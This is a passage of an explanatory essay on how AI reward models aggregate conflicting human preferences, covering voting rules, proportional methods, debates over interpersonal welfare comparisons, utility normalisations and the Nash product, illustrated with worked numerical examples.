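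We now add a near copy of each answer. Each copy has 0.01 less of the first feature, and Z's copy also has 0.01 more of the second. Everyone prefers Z's copy to Z, because the majority care more about the second feature and the minority want less of the first. But the fitted weights hardly change, so the copy loses more from the first feature than it gains from the second, and Z gets the higher score. The larger differences between X, Y and Z dominate the fit, and the small difference everyone agrees on has almost no influence.

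Training on the majority's choice for each pair, as Xiao and colleagues suggest, restores pairwise majority consistency. But *Axioms* proves that when rewards are linear, no rule that uses only the winner of each pair can guarantee unanimity, because such a rule can't distinguish a one-vote win from a unanimous one.

The paper's replacement is called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality (Pareto optimality is another name for unanimity). It works as follows:

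1. Work out each answer's Copeland score, the number of rivals it beats.
2. List every pair on which all annotators agree, and rule out any ranking that contradicts one of them.
3. Among the answers that some set of weights could put first without breaking these constraints, choose the one with the highest Copeland score.
4. Keep that answer in first place and choose the second in the same way, then continue until every answer has a place.
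5. Use any weights that produce the finished ranking as the reward function.

This rule meets both requirements. It also ranks an answer first whenever a majority of annotators do, and a winning answer still wins if it gains support. Each check in steps 3 and 4 is a small linear program, and the number of checks grows with the square of the number of answers, so the computation is manageable for a fixed list of answers.

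Getting the data is a bigger obstacle, because the rule requires the majority's preference on every pair and a record of which pairs are unanimous. If only one person judges each pair, every pair appears unanimous. The rule determines only the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning is also affected by the gaps between them, so the choice of weights in step 5 could affect the trained model. *Axioms* is theoretical and doesn't test the rule on a language model.

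### Fixing the data instead of the rule

In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) ask whether developers can respect unanimity while keeping the usual training method, which minimises a penalty (the "loss") over comparisons. They apply the question to written principles as well as people. For example, if one answer is more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another, a reward model trained on those three principles should score it higher.

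Unanimity can provably fail even with a more flexible reward model, such as a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and limited weights. Disagreement among annotators penalises large scores. This limits the size of the model's scores, so it fits the comparisons that are most common or involve the largest differences in features at the expense of others.

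Hollender and Kraiczy's solution changes the comparisons. The difference between two answers' features can be drawn as an arrow. They prove that if the arrows are spread evenly over all directions and have the same length, then fitting a linear reward with Bradley–Terry or a similar penalty satisfies unanimity, provided at least two annotators have different priorities. The guarantee also covers pairs of answers that no annotator compared.

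Developers can make the lengths equal by rescaling the feature differences before training. In the example with X, Y, Z and their copies, this is enough to put Z's copy above Z. In general, the differences must also cover all directions evenly, which may require reweighting the data or collecting more. A language model can have thousands of features, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons a developer would need.

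Pairwise majority consistency can fail even with such ideal data, though some researchers question whether it is desirable. If two groups have different priorities, it requires the reward to follow the larger group completely, so a group whose share falls from 51 to 49 percent loses all its influence. Ordinary fitting finds weights between the two groups' priorities, which some developers may prefer.

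### Weight in proportion to size

Kim and colleagues want each group's favourite answer to appear about as often as the group's share of the population. Pairwise data don't reveal those shares exactly, but they do set an upper limit. If 60 percent of people prefer blue to red, at most 40 percent can have red as their favourite. The method has two steps:

1. For each option, find the smallest share of people who prefer it in any pairwise contest. Call this share u.
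2. Give each option a probability equal to its u divided by the total of all the u values.

In the group of five, u is 0.6 for blue, 0.4 for red and 0 for green, so the model gives blue 60 percent of the time and red 40 percent, which matches the shares of first choices. In the group of nine, u is 4/9 for A, 5/9 for B and 3/9 for C, so the model gives them 33, 42 and 25 percent of the time. Their shares of first choices are 44, 22 and 33 percent. B gets more than its share because it does well in pairwise contests, while A and C each get three quarters of theirs.

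Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Kim and colleagues prove that with M options, no method that uses only pairwise data can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its proportional share. They also prove that no method can both give every group some weight and always choose a Condorcet winner. Developers can trade one aim against the other by multiplying each u by exp(βu) before calculating the probabilities. A β of 0 leaves the method unchanged, while a β of 10 raises blue's probability in the group of five from 60 to 92 percent.

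The researchers tested the method on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people. They measured how often a recommendation beat a randomly chosen film, and the lowest fraction of its proportional share that any group received:

| Method | Win rate | Lowest fraction of proportional share |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 78% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77% | 0 |
| Proportional method, β = 0 | 60% | 0.49 |

The proportional method's win rate was thus 18 percentage points lower than RLHF's, but it gave groups less to gain from misreporting their preferences. Misreporting could raise the probability of a group's favourite film by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and 1.2 under Nash learning, but by less than 0.1 under the proportional method with β set to 1.

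The results for language models are weaker. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on ten possible favourite colours, the lowest fraction was only 0.09 with β at 0. On more realistic requests about different levels of expertise, it was 0.14, barely above the 0.13 for direct preference optimisation. GPT-4.1 classified which group each answer suited, which added noise. Training takes about as much computation as RLHF and more than direct preference optimisation.

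### Minorities with more at stake

These methods count votes differently but still use votes as their data. In the Pell Grant example, a preference model records that the 20 percent of students with low incomes want the information, but not how much they gain from it. Majority-based methods therefore leave the information out.

| Method | Group of five | Group of nine | Pell Grant information |
|---|---|---|---|
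| Standard reward model | Red | B | Left out |
| Nash learning or self-play | Blue | B | Left out |
| Leximax Copeland, if features allow any ranking | Blue | B | Left out |
| Proportional method, β = 0 | Blue 60%, red 40% | A 33%, B 42%, C 25% | Included 20% of the time |

(The table ignores any penalty for moving away from the original model.)

Majority-based methods sometimes achieve higher average utility than the Borda count, as in the earlier three-answer example, but the Pell Grant case shows that they can also do badly. Researchers call the worst-case size of such losses "distortion."

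The proportional method gives the minority some influence, but the amount depends only on its size. Low-income students would still miss the information in four conversations out of five, and average utility would rise by 0.64 units, compared with 3.2 if the chatbot always included it. A group of the same size would also get its way a fifth of the time if it mildly preferred a different greeting or wanted the chatbot to insult its opponents. To treat these groups differently, a method would have to take into account what each preference is about or how much it matters to the people who hold it.

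## The dispute over comparing welfare between people

The Pell Grant example counted 20 units of utility for each low-income student against 1 for each high-income student, on the assumption that all those units are the same size. The group of five shows how much depends on such an assumption. Suppose a developer has learned the five annotators' utilities from their choices between gambles:

- The three who rank blue first value blue at 1, red at 0.9 and green at 0.
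- The two who rank red first value red at 1, green at 0.5 and blue at 0.

Red's utilities total 4.7, blue's 3 and green's 1. If the three valued red at only 0.1, red's total would drop to 2.3 and blue would lead. Nobody's ranking would change, so a rule that uses only rankings must choose the same answer in both cases.

Choices between gambles can distinguish the two cases. In the first case, the three would give up red only for a gamble with more than a 90 percent chance of blue, with green as the other outcome. In the second, a chance above 10 percent would be enough. But these choices can't show whether the three's units are the same size as the other two annotators' units. If everything mattered ten times as much to the three, blue would total 30 and red 29 in the first case, yet all five would make the same choices as before.

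Economists and philosophers disagree about whether a claim like "this matters ten times as much to her as it does to him" can be true, and about what could count as evidence for it.

### Levels, gains and theories of welfare

In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) distinguish level comparisons between people, which concern how well off they are, from unit comparisons, which concern the size of their gains and losses. In a companion paper, they give an example of each: Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, and the gap between them was larger than the gap between a child who gets an extra scoop of ice cream and one who doesn't.

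Neither kind of comparison implies the other. A developer could know that switching from blue to red helps two annotators more than it hurts the other three without knowing which of the five are better off. Adding up utilities requires unit comparisons, while giving priority to the worst-off person requires level comparisons.

The dispute also depends on what "welfare" means. Rossi, in *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons*, points out that one has to choose what to compare before asking whether the comparison is meaningful or possible. Someone who thinks welfare consists of pleasure can look for similar brain states in different people. Someone who thinks it consists of goods such as health, knowledge and friendship can compare people's circumstances. But if a life goes well to the extent that it satisfies the person's preferences, we have only a separate ranking for each person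 and no obvious way to connect one ranking to another. Value learning mostly relies on preferences, so it faces this last and hardest version of the problem.

### Unknowable, meaningless or a value judgement

Sceptics about interpersonal comparisons make at least three different claims, and a reply to one may leave the others standing.

Some economists have argued that nobody can know how people's welfare compares. William Stanley Jevons, writing in the nineteenth century, said that one mind might be a thousand times as sensitive as another, and that if this were so in every respect, nobody could ever discover the difference. Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, took people's valuations as given and argued that economists cannot go behind them. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, quotes him as saying that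 introspection cannot measure what goes on in someone else's mind and that "there is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people." This argument may rule out too much, because introspection also can't establish that another person is in pain, yet few economists would conclude that nobody ever knows it.

A stronger claim is that there is no fact about how one person's welfare compares with another's. Kenneth Arrow based his 1951 theorem on the view that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". If utility numbers only represent a person's choices, then one person's 0.9 is higher than another's 0.5 only because of the scales used to assign the numbers.

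In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Hausman (1995) gives the most careful argument for a claim of this kind. He assumes that welfare is literally preference satisfaction, so being better off than someone else must mean being higher in one's own ranking than they are in theirs. But a position in a ranking depends on which options are listed. Red is second of three for the blue supporters. If the developer splits blue into two slightly different answers, red becomes third of four, although nobody's welfare has changed. Once gambles count as options, infinitely many lie above and below every intermediate option. Rankings alone therefore allow comparisons only at the very top and bottom.

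If preferences also have measurable strengths with an upper and a lower limit, Hausman thinks the only meaningful way to compare them between people is a normalisation that scores everybody's best option 1 and worst option 0. He finds its results ethically implausible. Because he thinks morality needs comparisons of welfare, he rejects the idea that welfare is preference satisfaction. In *Extended preferences* (1998), Broome similarly argues that comparisons are impossible if all information about welfare comes from preferences, and he counts this against the preference-satisfaction view. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note* (1996), Weintraub replies that Hausman hasn't shown his normalisation to be the only option, and that his standard for rejecting a theory of welfare would also undermine other plausible theories.

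So an argument against comparing welfare between people can equally be an argument against the theory that welfare is preference satisfaction. Anyone who doubts this theory more than they doubt that Queen Victoria was better off than a slave should reject the theory. Rejecting it creates a different problem for developers, because perfect knowledge of everyone's preferences might still leave out part of what makes their lives go well.

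The remaining claim is that comparisons are value judgements presented as facts. Economists before Robbins often argued that moving income from rich to poor raises total utility, because an extra pound matters less to someone who already has many. Robbins objected that no observation could establish this. In his 1938 comment *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he retold a story about an official in India who tries to explain utilitarianism to a Brahmin. The Brahmin answers that he is ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable nearby. Robbins had no sympathy for this view, but he thought nobody could refute it by the methods that settle other questions of fact.

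Robbins did not want governments to stop comparing people's welfare. He described the practical implications of the dispute as "very slender". Colander, in *What Was "It" that Robbins Was Defining?*, reads him as keeping value judgements out of economic science while requiring them in applied policy. Some Austrian-school economists would ban comparisons of welfare between people from welfare economics, but Mises Wire, which publishes commentary from that school, acknowledges that Robbins's 1938 comment doesn't dismiss them as meaningless.

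Many economists nevertheless tried to do without comparisons. They could still recommend changes that everyone prefers, but this leaves blue and red unranked in the group of five. To rank options on which people disagree, they asked whether the winners from a policy could in principle compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Greaves and Lederman object that this test brings comparisons back by treating a dollar as worth the same to everybody, however rich. Suppose four high-income students would each pay $10 to avoid reading about the Pell Grant, and one low-income student can afford at most $30 to read about it. The test favours leaving the information out, by $40 to $30, partly because the student who needs it has little money.

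### Harsanyi's observer and theorem

The economist John Harsanyi defended utilitarianism with two arguments for adding up people's utilities. In the first, from 1953, an impartial observer chooses between policies without knowing which person they will be. The observer has an equal chance of being each person, with that person's circumstances and tastes. An observer who follows the standard theory of choice under risk will pick the policy with the highest average utility.

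An observer facing the group of five has a 60 percent chance of being a blue supporter and a 40 percent chance of being a red supporter. With the first set of utilities, red is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94 and blue is worth 0.6. With the second, red is worth 0.46 and blue is still worth 0.6. To calculate these values, the observer must know how being a blue supporter who gets red compares with being a red supporter who gets blue. The argument explains why an impartial person would average utilities, but it takes comparisons between different people's utilities as given.

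Harsanyi's second argument, from 1955, is a theorem about gambles. It has three conditions:

1. Each person's preferences between gambles follow expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk.
2. The group's preferences between gambles follow the same theory.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group.

The group's utility for any option x must then have the form

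W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + c

where uᵢ is person i's utility, wᵢ is a fixed weight and c is a constant. If the group must also prefer an option that some people prefer and nobody opposes, it can use positive weights for everybody.

Condition 3 means that the group's utility for a gamble can depend only on the list of everyone's expected utilities. Suppose a fair coin decides between two gambles. Each person's expected utility is then halfway between its values for the two gambles, and by condition 2, so is the group's utility. Other probabilities give averages weighted by those probabilities, so the group's utility changes at a constant rate along the straight line between any two lists, which is true only if it is a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant.

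Peter Diamond objected to condition 2 in 1967. Suppose only one of two people can have a treatment, and giving it to either would be equally good. Condition 2 implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than giving it to the first person. Many people think the coin toss is fairer. Accepting this view means either giving up expected utility theory for groups or counting a fair chance as part of the outcome.

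Someone who accepts all three conditions must still choose the weights. In the first case, red wins with equal weights. If each blue supporter gets a weight of 7 and each red supporter a weight of 1, blue wins, because the blue supporters' preference then counts for 7 × 0.3 = 2.1, against 2 for the red supporters'. Both sets of weights are consistent with the theorem. Equal weights are not automatically fair, because doubling one person's utilities and halving their weight produces the same group ranking. A weight therefore combines how much a person counts with how large their unit of utility is, and the theorem gives no way to separate the two.

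Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, further objected that nothing in the theorem shows that its utilities measure welfare. The utilities represent choices between gambles, which also reflect how cautious a person is.

Suppose gambles show that the three blue supporters have a utility of 1 for blue, 0.4 for red and 0 for green. Suppose also that the other two people have both a utility and a welfare of 1 from red and 0 from blue. Red then beats blue by 3.2 to 3 in total utility. But if the three blue supporters are cautious, their utility might be the square root of their welfare. Their welfare from red would then be only 0.4² = 0.16, while their welfare from blue and green would stay at 1 and 0. Blue would then beat red by 3 to 2.48 in total welfare. Both interpretations fit the same observed choices, so the developer can't use those choices to decide which total to use.

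Greaves and Lederman call the assumption that such utilities measure welfare gains "Bernoulli's hypothesis" and note that it has defenders, including Greaves. A defender can fairly ask what else would give exact meaning to the claim that one of a person's gains is twice as large as another. But even if the hypothesis is true, it does not determine how one person's units of welfare compare in size with another person's.

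### Imagining being someone else

Harsanyi's observer has to compare one person's life under one option with another person's life under a different option. An example is the judgement that it is better to be Ira in one situation than Jill in another. Arrow had denied in 1951 that comparisons of welfare between people have meaning, but he discussed judgements of this kind in the 1963 edition of his book under the name "extended sympathy".

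Greaves and Lederman explain how preferences could be used to compare welfare between people. Makena likes meat and Laurence likes fish. Makena may also prefer eating meat as herself, with her own tastes, to eating fish as Laurence, with his tastes, or the reverse. Philosophers call these extended preferences. Ranking such alternatives compares people's levels of welfare, and ranking gambles over these alternatives compares people's gains in welfare.

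Makena can't become Laurence, so one may doubt that a preference about doing so makes sense. Greaves and Lederman answer with an example from the philosopher John Perry, who knows that someone in a supermarket is spilling sugar but doesn't realise that it is him. He stops when he thinks "I am making a mess", which is a different thought from "John Perry is making a mess". People can have preferences about themselves in the same first-person way, and they can prefer things they know won't happen, as a sick person may prefer to be well.

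It is harder to say whose extended preferences should count. Hausman argues that no actual person's extended preferences can settle whether Ira is better off than Jill. The answer shouldn't depend on what bystanders would like. A bystander might also prefer to be Jill because her life is nobler, even if it is worse for her. And if bystanders prefer Ira's life because they believe he is better off, the belief explains the preference, so the preference can't make the belief true.

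Harsanyi argued that everyone's extended preferences are ultimately the same. Tastes have causes, such as genes and upbringing, and he thought that including those causes in the description of each life would remove the disagreement. Broome replies that this confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. In his example, Olga values intellectual achievement and Neil values high earnings. Olga would rather be an academic with an academic's tastes and upbringing than a banker with a banker's, and Neil would rather be the banker. Learning what caused each set of tastes gives neither of them a reason to change their mind.

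If extended preferences differ, someone must combine them, and the combination can form a cycle. Suppose Olga and Neil each prefer policy A to policy B for their own lives. Suppose also that everyone, including the two of them, would rather be Olga under B than Neil under A, and would rather be Neil under B than Olga under A. A welfare ranking that respects each person's view of their own life, as well as every unanimous preference, must then run:

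Olga under A > Olga under B > Neil under A > Neil under B > Olga under A

One could prevent this by requiring everyone to defer to Olga about Olga's life and to Neil about Neil's. Greaves and Lederman doubt that rational people must do so. Olga may understand Neil's preferences perfectly and still think so little of bankers' tastes that, if she had them, she would want them frustrated.

They conclude that a theory based on extended preferences has one of three problems. It can override what people want for their own lives. It can treat two lives as incomparable whenever anyone disagrees about them, which in a population the size of a country would make almost every pair incomparable. Or it can require all rational people to have the same extended preferences. This last option is circular, because preferences would be rational only if they matched the facts about welfare, and those facts are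 supposed to come from rational preferences.

This defeats the attempt to derive comparisons from preferences alone, but imaginative judgements can still be useful. The philosopher Matthew Adler treats most of them as beliefs about who is better off. Greaves and Lederman think this gives up on basing welfare on preferences, but a developer may not care whether welfare is based on preferences. An annotator who has been both rich and poor could have a well-informed opinion about whether the Pell Grant information does more good than harm. Such opinions can be mistaken or prejudiced, as the Brahmin's was, so they are evidence to weigh against other evidence.

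### Evidence from shared psychology

In everyday life, people judge each other's welfare from faces, voices and what others say they feel. Harsanyi defended this practice in his 1955 paper. He argued that if two people behave alike in every relevant respect, a hidden difference between them is "a completely gratuitous hypothesis", and a scientist should assume that they get the same utility from similar situations.

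List tests this argument by imagining much better evidence than anyone has. Even a complete record of people's choices, including choices between gambles, would not settle comparisons between people, for the reason Jevons gave. List therefore supposes that scientists can also measure a physical sign of utility gains, such as brain activity, on one scale for everybody. Two people with identical readings could still have different utility gains, if one feels ten times as much as the other but each unit of that person's feeling produces a tenth as much activity. Ruling this out requires assuming that utility produces the physical sign in the same way in everyone.

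List distinguishes three attitudes to this assumption. A realist thinks it is true, perhaps because feelings are identical to certain physical states. A pragmatist such as Harsanyi adopts it as good scientific practice, since it is simpler than the alternatives. A sceptic answers, in the philosopher Donald Davidson's words, that "there is no scientific reason to postulate anything at all".

The pragmatic argument is strongest for people who are visibly alike. If two people come from cultures that express distress differently, we can only guess that their outward signs mean the same thing. List also considers how readily a person chooses one option over another. This sign has the same weakness in reward models, where careful annotators produce larger gaps between scores than hurried ones.

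List's own defence of comparisons doesn't require the evidence to settle them. He distinguishes two ideas that sceptics often confuse. A claim is underdetermined if the evidence fits both it and a rival claim, and indeterminate if there is also no fact about which is correct. He compares utility to the meaning of words, as W. V. Quine described it. A linguist hears a speaker say "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit appears and translates it as "rabbit". "Undetached rabbit part" would fit the same observations if the linguist adjusted other translations to match. Quine thought that no fact decides between such schemes, yet people translate successfully because they share conventions for choosing one.

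Comparisons of utility could rest on conventions too. One is to assume that utility produces the same physical signs in everyone. Another is to treat certain morally significant situations as equally good or bad for everyone. For example, a society might decide that going from hunger to having enough food is an equal gain for everyone. It could then use people's choices between gambles to measure other gains as fractions of that one. If one student would run a 1 percent risk of hunger to get some information about financial aid and another would run a 2 percent risk, the second student gains about twice as much from it.

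This is a good answer to anyone who infers that comparisons are impossible because evidence doesn't settle them. But List concedes a lot to Robbins by describing the choice of significant situations as normative. The analogy with translation is also imperfect, because speakers seldom lose anything when a linguist picks one workable scheme over another, whereas a choice between utility scales can decide whether two people or three get what they want.

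### Which comparisons each rule needs

In 1970 Sen proposed a way to study aggregation without first resolving this dispute. One asks which comparisons a given rule relies on, rather than which comparisons are true. To do this, one lists all the ways of rescaling people's utilities that would leave the meaningful information unchanged. A legitimate rule must return the same group ranking after any of these rescalings.

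The fewer comparisons of welfare are meaningful, the more rescalings of utility a rule must give the same result under. In the table, u is a person's utility, and b is always positive. The last column lists rules that also meet Arrow's other conditions.

| What is comparable | Rescalings that must not change the group ranking | Rules this permits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and each person's utilities are ordinal | Any change that keeps each person's order, different for each person | Only dictatorship |
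| Nothing, but each person's utilities are cardinal | a + bu, with a different a and b for each person | Only dictatorship |
| Levels | Any change that keeps the order, the same for everyone | Maximin and leximin |
| Units | a + bu, with a different a for each person and one shared b | Sum of utilities |
| Levels and units | a + bu, with one shared a and one shared b | All of the above, and mixtures of sum and maximin |

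The second row may be surprising, since the developer knows how strongly each person prefers each option relative to the others. Sen proved that Arrow's theorem still applies with this information unless something is comparable between people. The two sets of utilities for the group of five show why. Multiplying the three blue supporters' utilities in the first set by 9 and then subtracting 8 leaves blue at 1, lowers red from 0.9 to 0.1, and lowers green from 0 to −8. The new utilities predict the same choices as the originals, so the rule must return the same ranking. For blue and red, they also match the utilities in the second set. Arrow's independence condition prevents the rule from using green's utilities to order blue and red, so it must order them the same way in both sets. The rule therefore can't use the strength of people's preferences, only their rankings.

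If utility levels can be compared between people, a rule can rank options by the lowest utility anyone gets, as maximin does. Maximin picks red in both cases, because blue leaves two people at 0 while red leaves nobody below 0.9 in the first case or 0.1 in the second. Squaring everyone's utilities doesn't change the choice. Leximin does the same but breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on.

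Kevin Roberts showed in 1980 that, under some further conditions, a rule that uses only welfare levels and treats everyone alike must follow the person at one fixed position, such as the worst off or the median. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers had shown in 1977 that such a rule must be leximin or its mirror image, which starts with the best-off person, if people who are equally well off under both options don't affect the result and an option that helps someone and hurts nobody counts as better. Adding a mild requirement of fairness towards the worse off leaves only leximin.

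Adding up utilities is not legitimate if only levels are comparable. When the three blue supporters value red at 0.4, red wins by 3.2 to 3. Squaring everyone's utilities keeps all the levels in the same order, but makes blue win by 3 to 2.48. Sen's objection to Harsanyi uses the same arithmetic, except that here the squaring applies to everyone.

When only units are comparable, the sum can be used but maximin cannot. Adding 10 to both red supporters' utilities raises every option's total by 20, so the sum ranks the options as before. But maximin switches from red to blue in the first case, because the worst-off person under blue now has 1, against 0.9 under red. D'Aspremont and Gevers proved that if units but not levels are comparable, the sum is the only rule that meets Arrow's conditions, treats everyone alike and favours any option that helps someone and hurts nobody.

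If levels and units are both comparable, a rule can balance average utility against inequality. For example, it could score each option by its average utility plus a multiple of its lowest utility. In the second case, blue wins by 0.60 to 0.56 if the multiple is 1, and red wins by 0.66 to 0.60 if it is 2. More information therefore gives the developer more rules to choose from, but the developer also has to make a value judgement about how much priority to give the worst off.

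List adds that a shared zero point, which separates outcomes that are good for a person from those that are bad, is enough to avoid Arrow's impossibility result even if nothing else is comparable between people. If the ratios between each person's own utilities are also meaningful, and all utilities are positive, one can rank options by multiplying people's utilities together. Multiplying one person's utilities by 10 multiplies every option's score by 10, so the ranking does not change.

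The table shows what each rule presupposes. For example, anyone who trains a model to maximise average utility relies on unit comparisons, whether or not they say so. The table doesn't show whether those comparisons are justified. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) quote Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond, who regard this as a serious defect of Sen's approach. Caradonna and Raines propose a theory of common units to fill the gap.

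### Partial comparability

Unit comparability, as the table defines it, requires an exact rate of exchange between people's utilities. Sen thought that people often know this rate only roughly. In his example, Nero enjoys playing his fiddle while Rome burns and everyone else suffers. One can say that total welfare fell without knowing exactly how Nero's pleasure compares with each Roman's suffering, because it fell at any remotely plausible rate.

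Sen called this partial comparability. The developer chooses a range of acceptable exchange rates and ranks one option above another only if it has the higher total at every rate in the range. Suppose one unit of a blue supporter's utility is worth k units of a red supporter's. Blue's total minus red's is then

- 0.3k − 2 in the first case, so red leads unless k is above about 6.7
- 2.7k − 2 in the second case, so blue leads if k is above about 0.74.

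If the developer accepts any rate from 0.5 to 2, red wins the first case and the second is undecided. Narrowing the range to 0.8 to 1.25 settles the second case for blue. If k could take any positive value, the method would rank only red over green, the one pair on which all five people agree. With an exact value of k, the method ranks every pair. Partial comparability covers everything between these extremes, so a developer can reject exact comparisons of welfare without rejecting all comparisons.

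The method works well when one side has much more at stake. In the Pell Grant example, showing the information raises total utility unless one unit of utility for a high-income student is worth more than five for a low-income student. A developer can reasonably doubt that the units are equal and still be confident that the ratio is below five.

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer, so the developer needs another basis for ordering the pairs that the method leaves undecided. Someone must also choose the range, and the sceptics' arguments apply to its limits as much as to an exact rate. If someone claimed that the high-income students had ten times the capacity for happiness, as the Brahmin claimed of himself, a range wide enough to allow for that claim would leave even the Pell Grant case undecided.

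## Methods for putting different people's utilities on one scale

Partial comparability leaves some pairs of options unranked because it does not fix a single exchange rate between people's utilities. A developer who needs a score for every answer can set the rate by convention, usually with a normalisation, which is a rule for rescaling each person's utilities so that they can be added to other people's. The rule uses only facts about each person's own utilities, such as the gap between their best and worst options, so nobody has to compare one mind with another.

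The choice of convention can decide the winner. Suppose choices between gambles give the group of five these utilities:

- The three who rank blue first value blue at 1, red at 0.3 and green at 0.
- The two who rank red first value red at 1, green at 0.1 and blue at 0.

### Four methods and two winners

Three methods rescale utilities and add them up, and a fourth multiplies them:

- Range normalisation sets each person's worst option to 0 and their best to 1.
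- Unit-sum normalisation sets each person's worst option to 0, then divides by the total, so that the person's utilities add up to 1.
- Variance normalisation subtracts each person's mean utility and divides by the standard deviation, so that everyone has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
- The Nash product measures each person's gain over their worst option, then multiplies everyone's gains together.

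The utilities above already run from 0 to 1, so range normalisation leaves them unchanged. Unit-sum normalisation divides each blue supporter's utilities by 1.3 and each red supporter's by 1.1. The standard deviation of a blue supporter's utilities is 0.419, and that of a red supporter's is 0.450. The Nash product is 1³ × 0² = 0 for blue and 0.3³ × 1² = 0.027 for red.

| Method | Blue | Red | Green | Winner |
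|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 3 | 2.9 | 0.2 | Blue |
| Unit-sum | 2.31 | 2.51 | 0.18 | Red |
| Variance | 2.43 | 1.86 | −4.29 | Blue |
| Nash product | 0 | 0.027 | 0 | Red |

The three sums differ only in the exchange rate between the two groups' utilities. If one unit of a blue supporter's utility is worth k units of a red supporter's, blue wins when 3 × 0.7k > 2, so k must be above about 0.95. Range normalisation sets k at 1, unit-sum at 0.85 and variance at 1.07. All three rates look reasonable, and a developer could easily choose one without realising that it decides the result.

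### The case for each normalisation

Range normalisation gives everyone the same maximum influence, since replacing a person's worst option with their best always adds 1 to the total. Economists use the name relative utilitarianism for the rule that ranks options by the sum of these scaled utilities. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens proved in 1999 that, for preferences between gambles, it is the only rule that satisfies a set of weakened versions of Arrow's conditions.

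Unit-sum normalisation gives everyone the same number of points to divide among the options. People who like only one option give it nearly all their points, while people who like several give each one fewer. In the group of five, red wins because each blue supporter gives 23 percent of their points to red, while each red supporter gives only 9 percent to green and none to blue.

The argument for variance normalisation is that range normalisation depends only on the utilities of each person's best and worst options. After variance normalisation, the average squared difference in utility between two randomly drawn options is the same for everyone, so people have equal influence over a typical choice.

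Each method treats people equally in some respect, but none of them shows that people have equal amounts at stake. With two options, all three give the same result as majority rule, because each person's preference for one option over the other becomes the same size. In the Pell Grant example, they therefore leave the information out, as 80 percent of people prefer. Normalising removes the difference between a loss of 1 unit and a gain of 20, although capturing such differences was the reason for measuring utility. Removing it is right if the difference only reflects how someone assigned the numbers, but a mistake if low-income students really have more at stake.

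Normalisations also depend on the list of options. Sen proved that if utilities can't be compared between people, dictatorship is the only possible rule, but his proof assumes Arrow's independence condition, which all three normalisations violate. Suppose the developer adds an insulting answer to the options for the group of five. The blue supporters place it as far below green as green is below blue, and the red supporters think it is as bad as blue. Range normalisation then raises the blue supporters' value for red from 0.3 to 0.65. Red now beats blue by 3.95 to 3, though nobody wants the insulting answer.

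Adding a copy of an option can have a similar effect. If the developer adds an exact copy of red, unit-sum normalisation splits red supporters' points between the two versions, and blue wins by 1.88 to 1.51. A language model can write any number of copies and bad answers, so the developer has to decide which answers to include before normalising.

### The Nash product

John Nash proposed solving bargaining problems by maximising the product of people's gains. In 1979 Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura used this product to rank options for a whole society. The product's main attraction is that rescaling one person's utilities doesn't change the ranking, so it needs no exchange rate between people's utilities.

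Maximising the product of people's gains is equivalent to maximising the sum of the logarithms of those gains. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore counts as much as a rise from 0.5 to 1, which favours options that leave nobody with very little. Someone who thinks a fair compromise should give everyone something has a reason to prefer the product to the sum of the gains.

Multiplying utilities can go too far, because it in effect lets each person veto their own worst option. In the group of five, blue's product is 0 because it is the worst option for two people. Red would still win if the blue supporters valued it at only 0.001, since its product would be one billionth. In a large population, every answer may be somebody's worst, so all the products are zero and the rule can't choose.

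A developer can avoid these zeros by measuring gains from a point below the worst option, but the choice of point can change the winner. If everyone's gains start 1 unit lower, red wins by 8.8 to 8. If they start 3 units lower, blue wins by 576 to 575. The winner changes at about 2.8 units. As the starting point gets lower, the product behaves more like a sum. The Nash product removes the need to compare units between people, but its result depends on where the zero point is set.

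### What people choose as a compromise

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people in the United States to choose between health proposals that affected three equally large groups. The proposals shortened waiting or travel times, lengthened lives or lowered the cost of a medical visit. In one case, a proposal saved two groups $101 each per visit and the third group $1, while another saved every group $51. The unequal proposal has the larger sum of savings (203 against 153), and the equal one has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201). A third proposal did worse on both measures.

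In each of four conditions, people gave 216 responses to cases where the product and sum rules selected different proposals. Without charts, they chose the product rule's proposal 116 times and the sum rule's 37 times. In the three conditions with charts, they chose the product rule's proposal between 145 and 165 times and the sum rule's between 24 and 38 times. One chart showed each proposal's total as an area, which should have made the proposal with the largest total easier to see, but people still preferred the product rule's proposal.

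People also preferred the product's choice to the choice made by a rule that maximises the lowest outcome, and to the choice made by a sum with a penalty for inequality. The researchers varied that penalty over its whole range, and wherever the two rules disagreed, more people preferred the product's choice.

The study is good evidence that people don't simply add up outcomes, but weaker evidence that they don't add up welfare. Participants saw dollars, minutes, days and years, not utilities. If they assumed that each extra dollar benefits a group less than the one before, they could have been maximising total welfare. Moore and colleagues note that the product ranks options the same way as a sum of logarithms. Asking for the "best compromise" may also have encouraged participants to look for equal outcomes.

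How often the choice of rule matters depends on the data. The two rules disagreed in 17 percent of randomly generated cases with outcomes from 1 to 101, and in 15 percent of cases from Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset of values that support or oppose an action. In data from the Moral Machine, they disagreed in only 0.7 percent of cases. The researchers describe these figures as rough because they vary greatly with the method used to turn the data into numbers.

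### Choice noise as a hidden scale

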